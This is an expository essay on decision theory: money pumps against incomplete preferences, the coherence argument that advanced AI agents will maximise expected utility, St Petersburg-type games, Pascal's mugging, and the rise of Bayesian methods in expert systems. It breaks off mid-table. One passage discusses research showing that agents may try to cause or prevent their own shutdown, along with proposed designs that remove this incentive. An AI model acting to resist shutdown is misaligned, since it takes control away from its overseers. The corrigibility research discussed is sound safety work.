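*Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) reports that defenders of the completeness axiom often answer that people do choose in the end. But a choice is not always evidence of a preference. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, point out that someone forced to choose between incomparable options may choose differently the next time. An observer who assumes that her preferences are complete will then think she is irrational,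 when she only lacks a preference between those options.

### A pump for incomplete preferences

Suppose the woman holds the better-paid army post. A trader offers her a place in a seminary instead, and since she prefers neither, she may accept. The trader then offers her the ordinary army post in exchange for the seminary place, and she may accept again, which would leave her in the army on lower pay than she started with.

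She does not have to make these swaps, and if she stops after one, she has only exchanged one career for another. Gustafsson argues that the first swap was a mistake, because it could leave her worse off and could not leave her with anything she preferred. He then shows that a woman who refuses such swaps can still be exploited through a longer series of offers.

This time she holds an ordinary army post, and the trader makes these offers in order, stopping as soon as she accepts one:

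1. She pays $10 and keeps the post.
2. She pays $20 and keeps the post.
3. She swaps it for the seminary.
4. She swaps it for the seminary and pays $10.

She would keep her post for nothing if she refused all four offers. But she might accept or refuse the fourth, so refusing the third could leave her in the seminary and $10 poorer, with no chance of anything she prefers to the seminary. As a precaution, she would therefore accept the third. At the second, she might pay $20, or refuse and go to the seminary. Refusing the first could therefore cost her $20 instead of $10, again with no chance of anything she prefers to paying $10. So she pays $10 at the start.

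Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, gives a simple rule for avoiding money pumps, which is never to accept an option worse than one you have already turned down. A woman who gives up the better-paid army post for the seminary will not accept the ordinary post afterwards. In the longer series, if she has refused to go to the seminary for nothing, she will not pay $10 to go there, and if she has refused to pay $10 to keep her post, she will not pay $20. She can refuse the first offer without risk. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Petersen develops this into a formal rule and proves that agents who follow it are immune to every pump in which their preferences compel each step.

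Gustafsson objects that an option the agent has turned down is no longer available, so it should not affect what she does now. At the fourth offer, she finds the seminary with a $10 fee no worse than the army, and on this view it should not matter that she could once have had the seminary free.

This question is fair, but it is a weaker objection to Thornley's rule than to the resolute professor's plan. To keep to her plan, the professor had to refuse a contract she wanted, whereas Thornley's rule never requires an agent to take an option when it prefers another available one. The rule only settles choices that the agent's preferences leave open. Gustafsson accepts this, but he sees nothing irrational in breaking the rule either, so a reasonable person might still pay. That matters for what reason requires, but an agent that follows the rule won't lose money this way, whether or not reason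 requires it to follow the rule.

Wentworth and Lorell raise another objection in *Why not subagents* (2023), arguing that agents with incomplete preferences will tend to make commitments that complete those preferences. Thornley replied that they had considered only agents who refuse every swap between options they cannot compare. That policy does work badly, because an agent who holds the ordinary army post will refuse the seminary even if they could then swap it for the better-paid post.

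An agent who follows Thornley's rule can accept both swaps and gain from them. As long as she has turned nothing down, she may also choose either the seminary or the army, whichever salary the army offers, while always taking the higher salary when both army posts are available. No single utility function fits these choices, because it would have to assign the seminary the same utility as each of two army posts whose utilities differ.

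### Sets of utility functions

Aumann proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy the other axioms, at least one utility function represents them even if they are incomplete. This function gives a higher expected utility to whichever of two lotteries she prefers, and equal expected utilities to lotteries she is indifferent between. But a higher expected utility does not show that she prefers a lottery, because she may be unable to compare the two.

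For example, we could give the ordinary army post a utility of 4, the better-paid post 5 and the seminary 6. This respects her only preference, which is for the higher salary, but so would giving the seminary a utility of 3. She goes to the seminary if she maximises the first function, and takes the better-paid army post if she maximises the second. Her preferences are consistent with both choices but don't determine which one she makes.

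Later theorists therefore represent such a person by the set of all utility functions consistent with her preferences. She prefers one option to another if every function in the set ranks it higher, and the options are incomparable if some functions rank one higher and some the other.

The committee still needs a rule for choosing. Aumann suggested allowing any option unless every member ranks the same alternative above it. The philosopher Isaac Levi allowed only options that at least one member puts first. Suppose there are two members, one who ranks the army above teaching and teaching above the seminary, and one who ranks them in the opposite order. Aumann's rule allows her to become a teacher, because the members do not agree on a better option, but Levi's rule does not, because neither member puts teaching first.

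Incomparability also causes trouble with independence. Suppose a shopper cannot say how much an apple is worth in oranges. One member of her committee gives each apple a utility of *w* and each orange 1 − *w*, and the others do the same with every other value of *w* between 0 and 1. She can have a basket with one apple and one orange, or toss a coin for three apples or three oranges. The expected utilities are

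$$\text{basket: } w+(1-w)=1\qquad\text{toss: } \tfrac12\times 3w+\tfrac12\times 3(1-w)=1.5$$

Every member favours the toss, so she prefers it to the basket. But she does not prefer three apples to the basket, since some members think apples nearly worthless, and she does not prefer three oranges to it either. She wants to toss the coin even though she knows she prefers neither result to the basket.

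*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that conflicts like this are unavoidable when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of outcomes. Such preferences cannot satisfy both independence and the condition that someone prefers one lottery to another only if they prefer some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. The paper proposes giving up independence. Someone who is not troubled by the shopper's choice can keep independence and give up the other condition instead.

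### The argument that AI agents will maximise expected utility

Money pumps have become important in the study of AI because some researchers use them to predict how advanced AI agents will behave. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, attribute the argument to Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both wrote early and influential work on the dangers of AI. Its steps are roughly these:

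1. An agent whose preferences violate the axioms can be led into a sure loss.
2. An advanced agent will avoid sure losses, because it notices them itself, or because its makers or competitors weed out agents that do not.
3. So the preferences of advanced agents will satisfy the axioms.
4. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, an agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms acts as if it were maximising expected utility.

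If this is right, we can say something about agents that nobody has built yet, however they are made. Many researchers have therefore treated AI safety as the problem of finding the right utility function, or of limiting the harm done by an agent that maximises the wrong one.

Thornley's title challenges the first step. Writers on AI safety had often cited "coherence theorems", which they took to show that any agent that cannot be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to choose a strategy when a better one is available. Thornley examined the theorems they cited, including von Neumann and Morgenstern's and Savage's, and found that none proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed the axioms, and their theorem does not concern losses. The first step therefore depends on a separate money pump for each axiom, and the pump for completeness fails against an agent that remembers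 what it has turned down.

The second step is also open to doubt. An AI agent that deals with thousands of strangers gives exploiters many more chances than the professor gave the dean, so it would be unwise to rely on pumps being rare. But an agent can stop trading when it notices that it is losing, without putting all its preferences in order. The effort of becoming perfectly consistent may also outweigh the benefit. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that, for a large class of utility functions, no agent can compute choices in a reasonable time that satisfy the axioms. They also cite the philosopher Adam Bales, who argues that behaving like an expected utility maximiser can take a lot of resources and bring only limited benefits. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, repeats the argument from money pumps but describes its assumption of unlimited computing power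 as a serious drawback.

AI developers may even want agents with incomplete preferences. Thornley has proved that an agent whose preferences distinguish finely enough between outcomes to be useful will often prefer that its shutdown button be pressed or that it not be pressed, and will try to bring about the outcome it prefers. An agent with no preference between being shut down early and carrying on, even when one of them is slightly improved, would have no reason to use resources to change which happens.

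This might not last. A reader of Petersen's *Invulnerable incomplete preferences* objected that the agent might pick one of the two plans when switched on, then act as though it preferred that plan. Benavoli and colleagues propose giving up continuity instead, by making obedience to a shutdown instruction infinitely more important than any task. If either design worked and people built it, the third step would be false.

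### Every agent maximises something

Suppose the argument succeeds and an advanced agent does maximise expected utility. We still need to know what its utility function is about. If it can be about anything, the prediction is empty. Take any agent at all, and let *h* be a complete history of what it does and what happens to it. Then define

$$u(h)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if every action in }h\text{ is one that the agent would take}\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

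The agent always gets a utility of 1, the highest possible, so it maximises expected utility. This works for an agent that does nothing, a point Zhi-Xuan and colleagues credit to Bales, Rohin Shah and Richard Ngo. It also works for the professor. If the history in which she pays the dean $60 has a utility of 1 and every other history has 0, she has lost nothing that matters to her.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) states a related result: a utility function can express any complete and transitive ranking of histories, provided the histories can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. To see why, let each history's utility be the sum of ½ᵏ over every history *k* ranked below it. A higher-ranked history always has a larger sum, because its sum includes every term in the lower one's sum, plus a term for the lower history itself. If we then rank lotteries by their expected utility, the ranking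 satisfies independence and continuity.

The argument therefore has a problem however outcomes are defined. If they are whole histories, every agent maximises some utility function, so the money pumps are unnecessary and we learn nothing about what the agent will do. If they are narrower, such as how much money the agent ends up with, the claim does rule out some behaviour. But an agent that seems to be losing money may care about something else, and one that avoids sure losses by its own standards need not maximise money.

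One reply is to count an agent as pursuing a goal only if a simple utility function explains its behaviour better than chance does. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) makes this precise for policies, the rules by which agents select actions. Xu and Rivera measure how much more likely a policy is to result from picking a reward function at random and finding a nearly optimal policy for it than from picking a policy at random. A stricter version uses reward functions that give nearly all the reward in a few situations, so an agent has to plan ahead to reach them.

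Xu and Rivera tested the measure on 10,000 small artificial worlds with ten states and four actions each, using optimal policies in half and random policies in the rest. The best clue to whether a policy was optimal was whether it stayed in the same state, which optimal policies seldom did. They also trained copies of a small language model on either one word fragment per text or all of them, as a rough stand-in for sparse and plentiful reward, and could tell from a copy's internal activity which training it had received. This shows that the two kinds of training affect a model's internal activity differently, but not that either copy has a goal.

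The measure at least allows the answer to be no, unlike the bare statement that an agent maximises some utility function. To predict what an agent will do, we would also need to know which function it maximises. *Math for AI safety* identifies a theory for inferring that function from how the agent was trained as an important advance still to be made.

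## Tiny probabilities of enormous stakes

An agent can satisfy all four axioms and still base its choices on very unlikely outcomes. This can happen when its utilities have no upper limit, so that for any good outcome there is another with twice the utility. Bernoulli's logarithmic utility has no upper limit. It grows slowly enough to give the original St Petersburg game a modest price, but not a version whose prizes grow fast enough.

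### Menger's prizes

In 1934 the Austrian mathematician Karl Menger did exactly that. Suppose a player owns *W* ducats, and her prize if heads first comes on toss *n* is

$$W e^{2^n}-W$$

Winning it multiplies her fortune by *e* to the power 2ⁿ, which adds 2ⁿ to its logarithm. The chance of winning it is 1/2ⁿ, so every possible ending adds one unit to her expected gain in utility:

$$\tfrac12\times 2+\tfrac14\times 4+\tfrac18\times 8+\dots=1+1+1+\dots=\infty$$

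A player with 1,000 ducats wins 6,389 if the first heads comes on the first toss, 53,598 if it comes on the second and nearly three million if it comes on the third. Prizes can also be chosen to give the game infinite expected utility under any other utility function without an upper limit, because for every *n* some prize has a utility of at least 2ⁿ.

Economists took Menger to have proved that a player with logarithmic utility would pay any finite price for this game. In *Menger 1934 revisited*, Peters objects that Menger left the price out of the calculation. With logarithmic utility, no prize makes up for a chance of being left with nothing. A player who has 1,000 ducats and is sure to win at least 6,389 would therefore pay any price below the total of 7,389, if she could borrow the money, but would refuse to pay 7,389 or more.

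Peters is right about the price, but logarithmic utility still fails if the player already has a ticket and somebody offers to buy it. Any sum of money would leave her with a finite utility, while the ticket's expected utility is infinite. She must therefore turn down every offer, even all the money in the world, although half the time the ticket pays only 6,389 ducats.

Richard Jeffrey dismissed such games, arguing that anyone who offers one is a liar because nobody has an unlimited bank. Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson reply that if the player thinks there is any chance the offer is genuine, its expected utility is still infinite, because any positive fraction of infinity is infinite (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The St. Petersburg Paradox*).

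### The Pasadena game

Nover and Hájek (2004), in *Vexing expectations*, described a game that has no expected utility at all, not even an infinite one. A fair coin again decides the payoff. If heads first comes on toss *n*, the player wins 2ⁿ/*n* units of utility when *n* is odd and loses 2ⁿ/*n* when *n* is even. Multiplying each payoff by its probability and adding the results in the order of the tosses gives

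$$1-\tfrac12+\tfrac13-\tfrac14+\tfrac15-\dots=\ln 2\approx 0.69$$

Now take the same terms, but put two losses after each gain:

$$\left(1-\tfrac12\right)-\tfrac14+\left(\tfrac13-\tfrac16\right)-\tfrac18+\dots=\tfrac12-\tfrac14+\tfrac16-\tfrac18+\dots=\tfrac12\ln 2\approx 0.35$$

The gains alone add up to infinity, and so do the losses, so we can reach any total by changing the order in which we add them. Nover and Hájek imagine the payoffs written on a stack of cards, one for each possible ending. If someone drops the cards and restacks them in a different order, the sum changes even though the game is the same.

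The Altadena game is the Pasadena game with every payoff raised by one unit. It is obviously the better game, yet expected utility maximisation cannot rank it higher, because neither game has an expected utility. The philosopher Mark Colyvan proposes subtracting the Pasadena payoff from the Altadena payoff for each possible outcome and averaging the differences, which favours Altadena by one unit. This method does not tell a player how much to pay for either game.

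In 2008 Kenny Easwaran proposed valuing a single play of the Pasadena game at ln 2, because a player who commits herself in advance to enough plays is almost certain to average close to ln 2 per play. This is the old appeal to the long run, and the player may play only once. Alexander (2011), in *Expectations and choiceworthiness*, uses a modified game to argue that such an average can be a very poor guide to the worth of one play.

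### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

A single prize can cause problems for expected utility maximisation if it is valuable enough. Blaise Pascal argued that eternal life with God is infinitely valuable, so anyone who gives God's existence a probability above zero should wager on it. Even if that probability is one in a billion, the expected utility of wagering is infinite. But tossing a coin to decide whether to wager also has infinite expected utility, as does doing nothing and perhaps being converted in old age. So a life of faith, which Pascal wanted to recommend, has no higher expected utility than any other choice that might lead to one.

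Pascal's mugging, by contrast, uses only finite numbers. According to the EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging*, it first appeared in a blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people. Nick Bostrom later turned it into a dialogue, and *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* quotes the central calculation. A mugger without a weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic with extra days of happy life. Pascal values the wallet at one happy day. He puts the chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep the promise, however generous it is, at one in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion days, or 10¹⁸, and the expected gain is

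$$10^{-16}\times 10^{18}=100\ \text{days}$$

Pascal gives up one day for an expected hundred. If he had put the chance at 10⁻³⁰, the mugger could have promised 10³² days.

Pascal's best reply is that larger promises are less believable. If the chance of receiving *N* days is never more than 1/(2*N*), no promise is worth more than half a day to him. But he would have to be that sceptical about promises of every size, and he has already admitted a small fixed chance that the mugger can deliver whatever he promises.

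He could also borrow an objection to the wager, that there are many possible gods and some may punish those who bet on the wrong one. Perhaps another being with magic powers rewards people who keep their wallets. If that is exactly as likely, the two prospects cancel out. But the two chances have to be very close. With 10¹⁸ days at stake, a difference of more than 10⁻¹⁸ is enough to outweigh the wallet, and with 10³⁰ days, a difference of more than 10⁻³⁰ is enough.

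*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* presents a version of the mugging without magic. The mugger gets Pascal to agree that the Earth will be habitable for about a billion years, with a billion people alive at a time, so about ten quadrillion people could still come to exist. Lowering the chance of human extinction by one in a quadrillion then adds ten lives in expectation. Someone who counts those lives like any others, and adds them up, should prefer that reduction in risk to saving nine people for certain.

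### Fifty thousand trades with the devil

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call a theory "reckless" if it always favours such long shots once the prize is large enough. More exactly, for any sure good *x* and any probability *p* above zero, there is some finite good *y* such that a chance *p* of *y* is better than *x* for certain. Other philosophers call nearly the same condition "fanaticism". If getting nothing has a utility of 0, an expected utility maximiser prefers the long shot when

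$$p\,u(y)>u(x)\qquad\text{or}\qquad u(y)>\frac{u(x)}{p}$$

There is such a *y* for every *x* and *p* exactly when utility has no upper limit.

Beckstead and Thomas explain why recklessness is hard to reject, although most people would reject it. In their example, you are on your deathbed, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. You accept, and the devil then offers a hundred years with probability 0.999². Each further trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

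| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | about 0.5 |
| 5,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ | about 0.007 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each trade looks like a bargain, but if you accept them all, you will almost certainly die that night.

If you think the last ticket is better than God's, you are reckless. If you would refuse one of the trades however many years the devil offered, you are what Beckstead and Thomas call "timid", because at some point you think a slight fall in the chance of a good outweighs any increase in its size. Otherwise, you think each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first, which violates transitivity and can leave you open to a money pump like the dean's.

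The argument does not depend on the figures in the story. Unless a theory is timid, we can always get from certainty down to any chance above zero in a finite number of small steps, each an improvement. By transitivity, the last prospect is then better than the first, so the theory is reckless.

### A ceiling on utility

The simplest way to be timid is to give utility an upper limit. Suppose the utility of *n* more happy years is *n*/(*n* + 100), which rises with every year but never reaches 1. God's ticket then has a utility of about 0.01, and the first five trades raise the expected utility in turn to 0.091, 0.499, 0.906, 0.986 and 0.9940. The sixth would lower it to 0.9939, so you stop after the fifth, with a 99.5 per cent chance of 100,000 years.

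The mugger's argument also fails. No promise can add more than 1 to Pascal's utility, and he gives the mugger a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of keeping his word, so the offer's expected utility is at most 10⁻¹⁶. A single day of life is worth about 0.00003. No gamble can have infinite expected utility either, however fast its prizes grow.

A formal argument also supports a ceiling on utility. Without one, some game like Menger's has infinite expected utility, and so does any gamble that offers a chance of playing it. No such gamble can be exactly as good as a sure sum, so the game violates continuity. Savage's axioms also imply a ceiling. *Utility need not be bounded*, an online essay, treats this as a flaw and proposes replacement axioms that also allow unbounded utilities.

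Someone whose utility has a ceiling must be nearly indifferent between very large goods. On the curve above, a million happy years and a billion billion happy years differ in utility by less than 0.0001. Beckstead and Thomas give a sharper example, in which you live ten billion happy years if a coin lands heads and suffer an hour of misery if it lands tails. Somebody offers to raise the prize for heads to 10⁸⁰ happy years if you accept one more second of misery on tails. If ten billion years already brings you close enough to the ceiling, you should decline.

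If the value of the whole world has a ceiling, the world may already be close to it because of lives that nobody here can influence. If remote galaxies once contained enough happy people, greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty would be worth almost nothing, a conclusion Beckstead and Thomas do not find credible.

Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, examines this argument, which draws on the idea that we can judge what happens in one place without considering the rest. That idea cannot hold without exception. A St Petersburg game whose prizes are 2, 4, 8 and so on new lives provides a counterexample. Under one plan, each of two galaxies receives the full prize from a single game. Under another, a coin toss picks one galaxy to receive two lives, and the other receives twice the game's prize. Each galaxy has the same chances under both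 plans: ½ of two lives, ¼ of four, ⅛ of eight, and so on. The plans are therefore equally good when we judge each galaxy separately, but the second always creates two more lives in total.

So everyone must sometimes consider the whole outcome, including distant lives, even if they reject a ceiling on utility. People who reject a ceiling can still say that distant lives should not matter in choices with only finitely many outcomes, such as whether to relieve poverty, and the objection to a ceiling still applies to those choices.

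Even with a ceiling on utility, expected utility maximisation can still favour some odd long shots. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose records suggest that life has always been splendid, though a conspiracy theory says that earlier generations falsified them. If the records are true, the world is so near the ceiling that a modest benefit to everyone alive adds hardly anything. It may then be better to choose a benefit that goes to only a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true.

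### Ignoring small probabilities

Nicolaus Bernoulli could not say which probabilities are small enough to ignore. In 1777 the French naturalist Buffon set the threshold at one in 10,000. Mortality tables gave odds of 10,189 to 1 against a 56-year-old man dying within a day, and Buffon observed that a healthy man of that age ignores this risk. His observation describes how people behave but doesn't show that they should ignore such risks.

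A threshold also makes choices depend on how we divide up events. Suppose a raffle ticket has one chance in 1,000 of winning a holiday. That is above Buffon's limit, so the ticket is worth something. If the organisers add that the winner will go to one of 20 equally likely hotels, the chance of winning a holiday at any given hotel is one in 20,000, and the ticket becomes worthless. For the same reason, someone who shuffles a pack of cards would have to ignore every possible order, since each has a probability of about one in 8 × 10⁶⁷.

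Small risks also add up. A person who faces half a million independent dangers, each with a one-in-a-million chance of killing her, has a 39 per cent chance of dying. Nicholas Smith, who defended a modern version of the idea in 2014, therefore lets the threshold vary from one decision to another. Smith argues that no practical rule can require infinite precision, so a rational person may ignore chances below some level. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that merely allowing people to ignore them is too weak, because the principle also allows someone to take them into account and pay a fortune to play the St Petersburg game.

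Beckstead and Thomas repair the idea by ignoring the extremes of a prospect instead of individual unlikely outcomes. With a threshold of one in 100,000, we set aside any payoff so good that the chance of doing at least as well is below the threshold, and any payoff so bad that the chance of doing at least as badly is below it. We use these payoffs only to break ties. The raffle keeps its value however many hotels there are, because the total chance of winning a holiday is one in 1,000.

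Ignoring probabilities below a threshold removes the mugger's promise from consideration, but it leads to strange choices near the threshold. Creating 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than creating one life with a probability just above it. And if utility has no upper limit, a 1.1 in 100,000 chance of a large enough prize is still better than any certain outcome. Taking that gamble is hardly less reckless than taking one with a 1 in 100,000 chance.

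Ignoring small probabilities may also change less than people hope. Many people reject the case for giving priority to the far future because it seems to rest on tiny chances of affecting vast numbers of people. Petra Kosonen argues in a working paper that discounting small probabilities does not defeat that case. That depends on how small the chances are, and the risk of human extinction may well be above any sensible threshold for ignoring it.

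### Goods that outrank any amount of others

A third approach gives up continuity. We sort goods into higher and lower and give each outcome a pair of utilities, one for each kind. To compare two options, we look first at the expected utility from higher goods, and consider lower goods only if the options tie exactly. Philosophers call this a lexical ranking, because a dictionary orders words the same way, by the first letter and then by the second.

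Such a ranking can make sense of Pascal's wager without dividing infinity. If salvation is the higher good, a sure wager beats tossing a coin to decide whether to wager, because it doubles the chance of salvation. The ranking also ends the devil's series of trades. Suppose that the first 80 years of further life are a higher good and any years after that a lower one. God's ticket gives one year of the higher good. The first trade raises the expected number of such years to 9.99 and the second to 79.84. The third would lower it to 79.76, so you refuse it and keep the ticket that offers a hundred years.

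But you would have to refuse the devil however small the extra risk, even if he offered 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years and the chance of the higher good fell by only one in a trillion trillion. The same holds for every choice that affects the higher good. The ranking puts a 50 per cent chance of it above a chance 10⁻³⁰ smaller combined with any amount of the lower good. The lower good was supposed to have some value, but it can decide a choice only when the options offer exactly the same chance of the higher good. Such ties hardly ever occur, because almost anything we do has some slight effect on the chance of almost anything else.

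Benavoli and colleagues want an AI agent to give this priority to obeying a shutdown instruction, and suggest that the developer's instructions could outrank those of users in the same way. If an agent that estimates probabilities applied this priority literally, it would sacrifice any amount of useful work for the slightest increase in its chance of obeying. A designer could avoid this by making obedience a fixed rule about which actions are allowed, instead of an outcome the agent tries to make more likely.

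### Accepting the long shots

Since each way of avoiding recklessness has such problems, some philosophers, including Hayden Wilkinson, defend accepting it. They argue that our intuitions about enormous numbers are poor, and that in real life we rightly suspect anyone who offers enormous payoffs. Beckstead and Thomas reply that recklessness conflicts with principles that don't depend on intuitions about size. With two independent St Petersburg games whose prizes are in utility, the second game's prize will be finite however it turns out, so you would rather have the first game, still unplayed, than that prize. You know this in advance, which seems to make the first game better, but it can't be better because the two games are exactly alike.

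Recklessness also leads to a version of Pascal's wager. If a tiny chance of some finite good is better than a sure thing, the same tiny chance of an infinite good must be better still. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that our descendants have reached the limits of technology and are almost certain that infinite value is impossible. They can build a magnificent but finite utopia, or spend their resources looking for a way to create infinite value. If they are reckless, they will probably keep looking even as they grow more certain that they will fail.

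For now, the practical difference may be small, because whatever helps civilisation survive and flourish probably also gives it the best chance of any infinite good. The reasons for acting would still be odd. You would avoid smoking mainly because you might live until someone discovers how to give you infinite value, and only slightly because of lung cancer.

A person who rejects recklessness may still be committed to it if she is unsure which theory of value is right. Suppose she gives a probability of 99 per cent to a theory that puts a ceiling on utility and 1 per cent to one that does not, and averages their utilities using those probabilities as weights. One per cent of something that grows without limit also grows without limit, so the average has no ceiling and she must be reckless. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman propose that she act only on the theory she finds most probable. She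 can then refuse the mugger, but she must also ignore a theory she thinks is 49 per cent likely to be true, however much is at stake if it is.

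## How artificial intelligence adopted the rule

John von Neumann helped found both decision theory and artificial intelligence. In the 1940s he and Morgenstern set out the axioms of expected utility, and he also helped develop the serial computer, which carries out one instruction at a time. The two fields soon diverged. *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems* (Henrion, Breese and Horvitz, 1991) recounts that AI researchers became more interested in symbols than in numbers, and in programs that solve problems on their own. In 1958 the computer scientist John McCarthy proposed that an agent should take any action that it believes is certain to achieve one of its goals. McCarthy's rule requires neither probabilities nor utilities, but it gives no guidance when the agent isn't certain that any action will work.

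### Settling for good enough

Herbert Simon, an economist and another founder of AI, objected that expected utility demands too much of the person choosing. She must know every possible outcome, put a value on each, and either know what each option will lead to or attach probabilities to its possible results. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon found no evidence that people do this in any complex choice.

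Simon proposed that people divide outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones and take the first option that seems satisfactory, which he later called "satisficing". A chess player, for example, looks for a good move rather than the best one. Simon estimated that the next 16 moves of a game can be played in about 10²⁴ ways. In two positions he tried, a player looking only for lines that led to a clear win had fewer than 100 to examine.

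In another of Simon's examples, a person selling a house considers $15,000 acceptable. She would surely prefer $25,000 to $16,000, but he argued that offers often come one at a time, so she may have to accept or refuse $16,000 without knowing what the next buyer would pay.

A seller who knows the probabilities of the offers on every later day can calculate the lowest price to accept. Suppose she gets one offer a day, equally likely to be $12,000, $15,000 or $18,000, and must sell by the third day. If she waits until then, she will get $15,000 on average. She should therefore refuse $12,000 on the second day, which makes reaching that day worth (15,000 + 15,000 + 18,000)/3 = $16,000. So on the first day she should accept only $18,000. Simon thought a seller who didn't know the probabilities would start with a high price and adjust it as offers came in. More generally, people raise their standards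 when satisfactory options are easy to find and lower them when they are not.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, Simon introduced the term "bounded rationality" in 1957 for the kind of rationality open to agents with limited knowledge and computing power. He accepted that we could calculate how long a person should keep looking if the costs of searching were known, but argued that people usually don't know them. This is a good reason to stop short of a full calculation, but it gives the seller no way to judge whether her standard is too low.

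### Programs for diagnosis

Some early work on medical diagnosis did use decision theory. *Reasoning foundations of medical diagnosis* (Ledley and Lusted, 1959) introduced physicians to logic, probability and the theory of value. Few physicians had computers, so the article also explained how to build a database of cases from edge-notched cards (History of Information).

In 1968 Gorry and Barnett described a program for diagnosing heart disease. Like most such programs, it relied on two simplifying assumptions: that each patient has exactly one of the diseases on the list, and that once we know the disease, one symptom tells us nothing about another. The probability of disease *h*, given findings *f*₁ to *f*ₘ, is then

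$$P(h\mid f_1,\dots,f_m)=\frac{P(h)\,P(f_1\mid h)\cdots P(f_m\mid h)}{\sum_{k}P(k)\,P(f_1\mid k)\cdots P(f_m\mid k)}$$

where the sum runs over all the diseases. With ten diseases and 20 findings, the program needs 209 numbers. Without the assumptions, a patient could have any of 1,024 combinations of diseases, each with its own probabilities for every combination of findings, and the program would need more than a billion.

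Both assumptions are often false. Patients can have two diseases at once, and fever and sweating tend to occur together, so a program that treats them as separate evidence counts nearly the same evidence twice. Critics called the method "Idiot's Bayes", but it worked rather well. A program by de Dombal and colleagues correctly diagnosed over 90 per cent of cases of acute abdominal pain, while expert physicians averaged between 65 and 80 per cent.

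### Why researchers gave up decision theory

The programs were accurate but failed to win physicians over. Henrion and colleagues say this was because they were clumsy, did not fit into a physician's working day and relied on unrealistic assumptions. Many AI researchers also concluded that a realistic version would need too much computation and that tables of probabilities could not express what an expert knows.

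AI researchers turned to rules of the form "if these findings are present, suspect this disease". MYCIN, a program for diagnosing bacterial infections, attached a "certainty factor" to each rule, from −1 if the findings ruled out the conclusion to 1 if they fully confirmed it. If two rules supported the same infection with factors of 0.6 and 0.5, MYCIN combined them into 0.6 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8. An expert could state such rules one by one, without estimating how common each infection was.

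The drawback of that convenience was that MYCIN in effect treated all infections as equally common, even though how common a disease is affects how likely it is to be the cause. For example, mononucleosis, which is fairly common, and Hodgkin's disease, which is rare, can look alike in a lymph node. If a sample fits both equally well and mononucleosis is a hundred times as common, it is also a hundred times as likely to be the cause.

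Rules also handle competing explanations badly. Suppose somebody has a 10 per cent chance of having a cold and, independently, a 10 per cent chance of having an allergy attack. Either one always causes sneezing, and nothing else does. If the person sneezes, the chance of a cold rises to 0.1/0.19, or about 53 per cent. Then we notice a cat, which raises the chance of an allergy attack to 90 per cent before we take the sneezing into account. The chance of a cold falls to 0.1/0.91, or about 11 per cent. The cat has no effect on colds, but it makes an allergy the more likely explanation for the sneezing. A programmer could add a special rule for this case, but would need another for every similar one.

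In one simple test, evidence changed certainty factors only half as much as it should have, and in a quarter of cases it moved them in the wrong direction. These errors seldom affected the treatments MYCIN recommended, which helps to explain why its users could overlook them.

### Belief networks and influence diagrams

Decision theory returned in the 1980s, when researchers found ways to drop the old assumptions without needing a billion numbers. Judea Pearl and others developed belief networks, diagrams in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the probabilities of the second depend on the first. In the sneezing example, arrows run from the cat to the allergy, and from the allergy and the cold to the sneezing. Missing arrows show which variables do not directly depend on each other, so the network needs only eight numbers for these four yes-or-no variables, while a full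 table needs 15.

A symptom with many causes would still need a huge table of probabilities, so researchers often assume that each cause produces it independently. If a cold causes sneezing half the time and an allergy 80 per cent of the time, the two together cause it with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9. One large medical network linked each symptom to about 80 diseases on average. For such a symptom, the assumption reduced the number of probabilities needed from about 10²⁴ to 81, one for each disease and one for unlisted causes.

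An influence diagram adds decisions and utility to a belief network. A diagram for a heart patient might have rectangles for the decisions whether to X-ray the arteries and whether to operate, ovals for uncertainties such as the state of the arteries, and a diamond for the patient's utility, which depends on length of life, quality of life and cost. Arrows into a decision show what the physician will know when she makes it.

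*Decision Theory in Expert Systems and Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Breese and Henrion, 1988) surveyed these methods and helped to bring the two fields back together. The methods also worked well in practice. When the developers of PATHFINDER, a program for diagnosing diseases of the lymph nodes, switched it from its earlier scheme to probabilities, their expert noticed the improvement without knowing what had changed. A commercial version of the program sold more than 250 copies.

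The two approaches also used experts' judgement differently. Henrion and a colleague built two programs to advise on diseased apple trees. They tuned the rule-based one until it agreed with the expert, so it could not have corrected his judgement. The other used an influence diagram that included the costs of treatment, and in one case it calculated that fungicide was barely worth using. The expert disagreed at first but changed his mind after going through the analysis.

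### When to treat and when to test

A small medical decision shows how such a program chooses. A physician must decide whether to treat a patient who may be ill, with these utilities:

| Act | The patient is ill | The patient is well |
|---|---|---|
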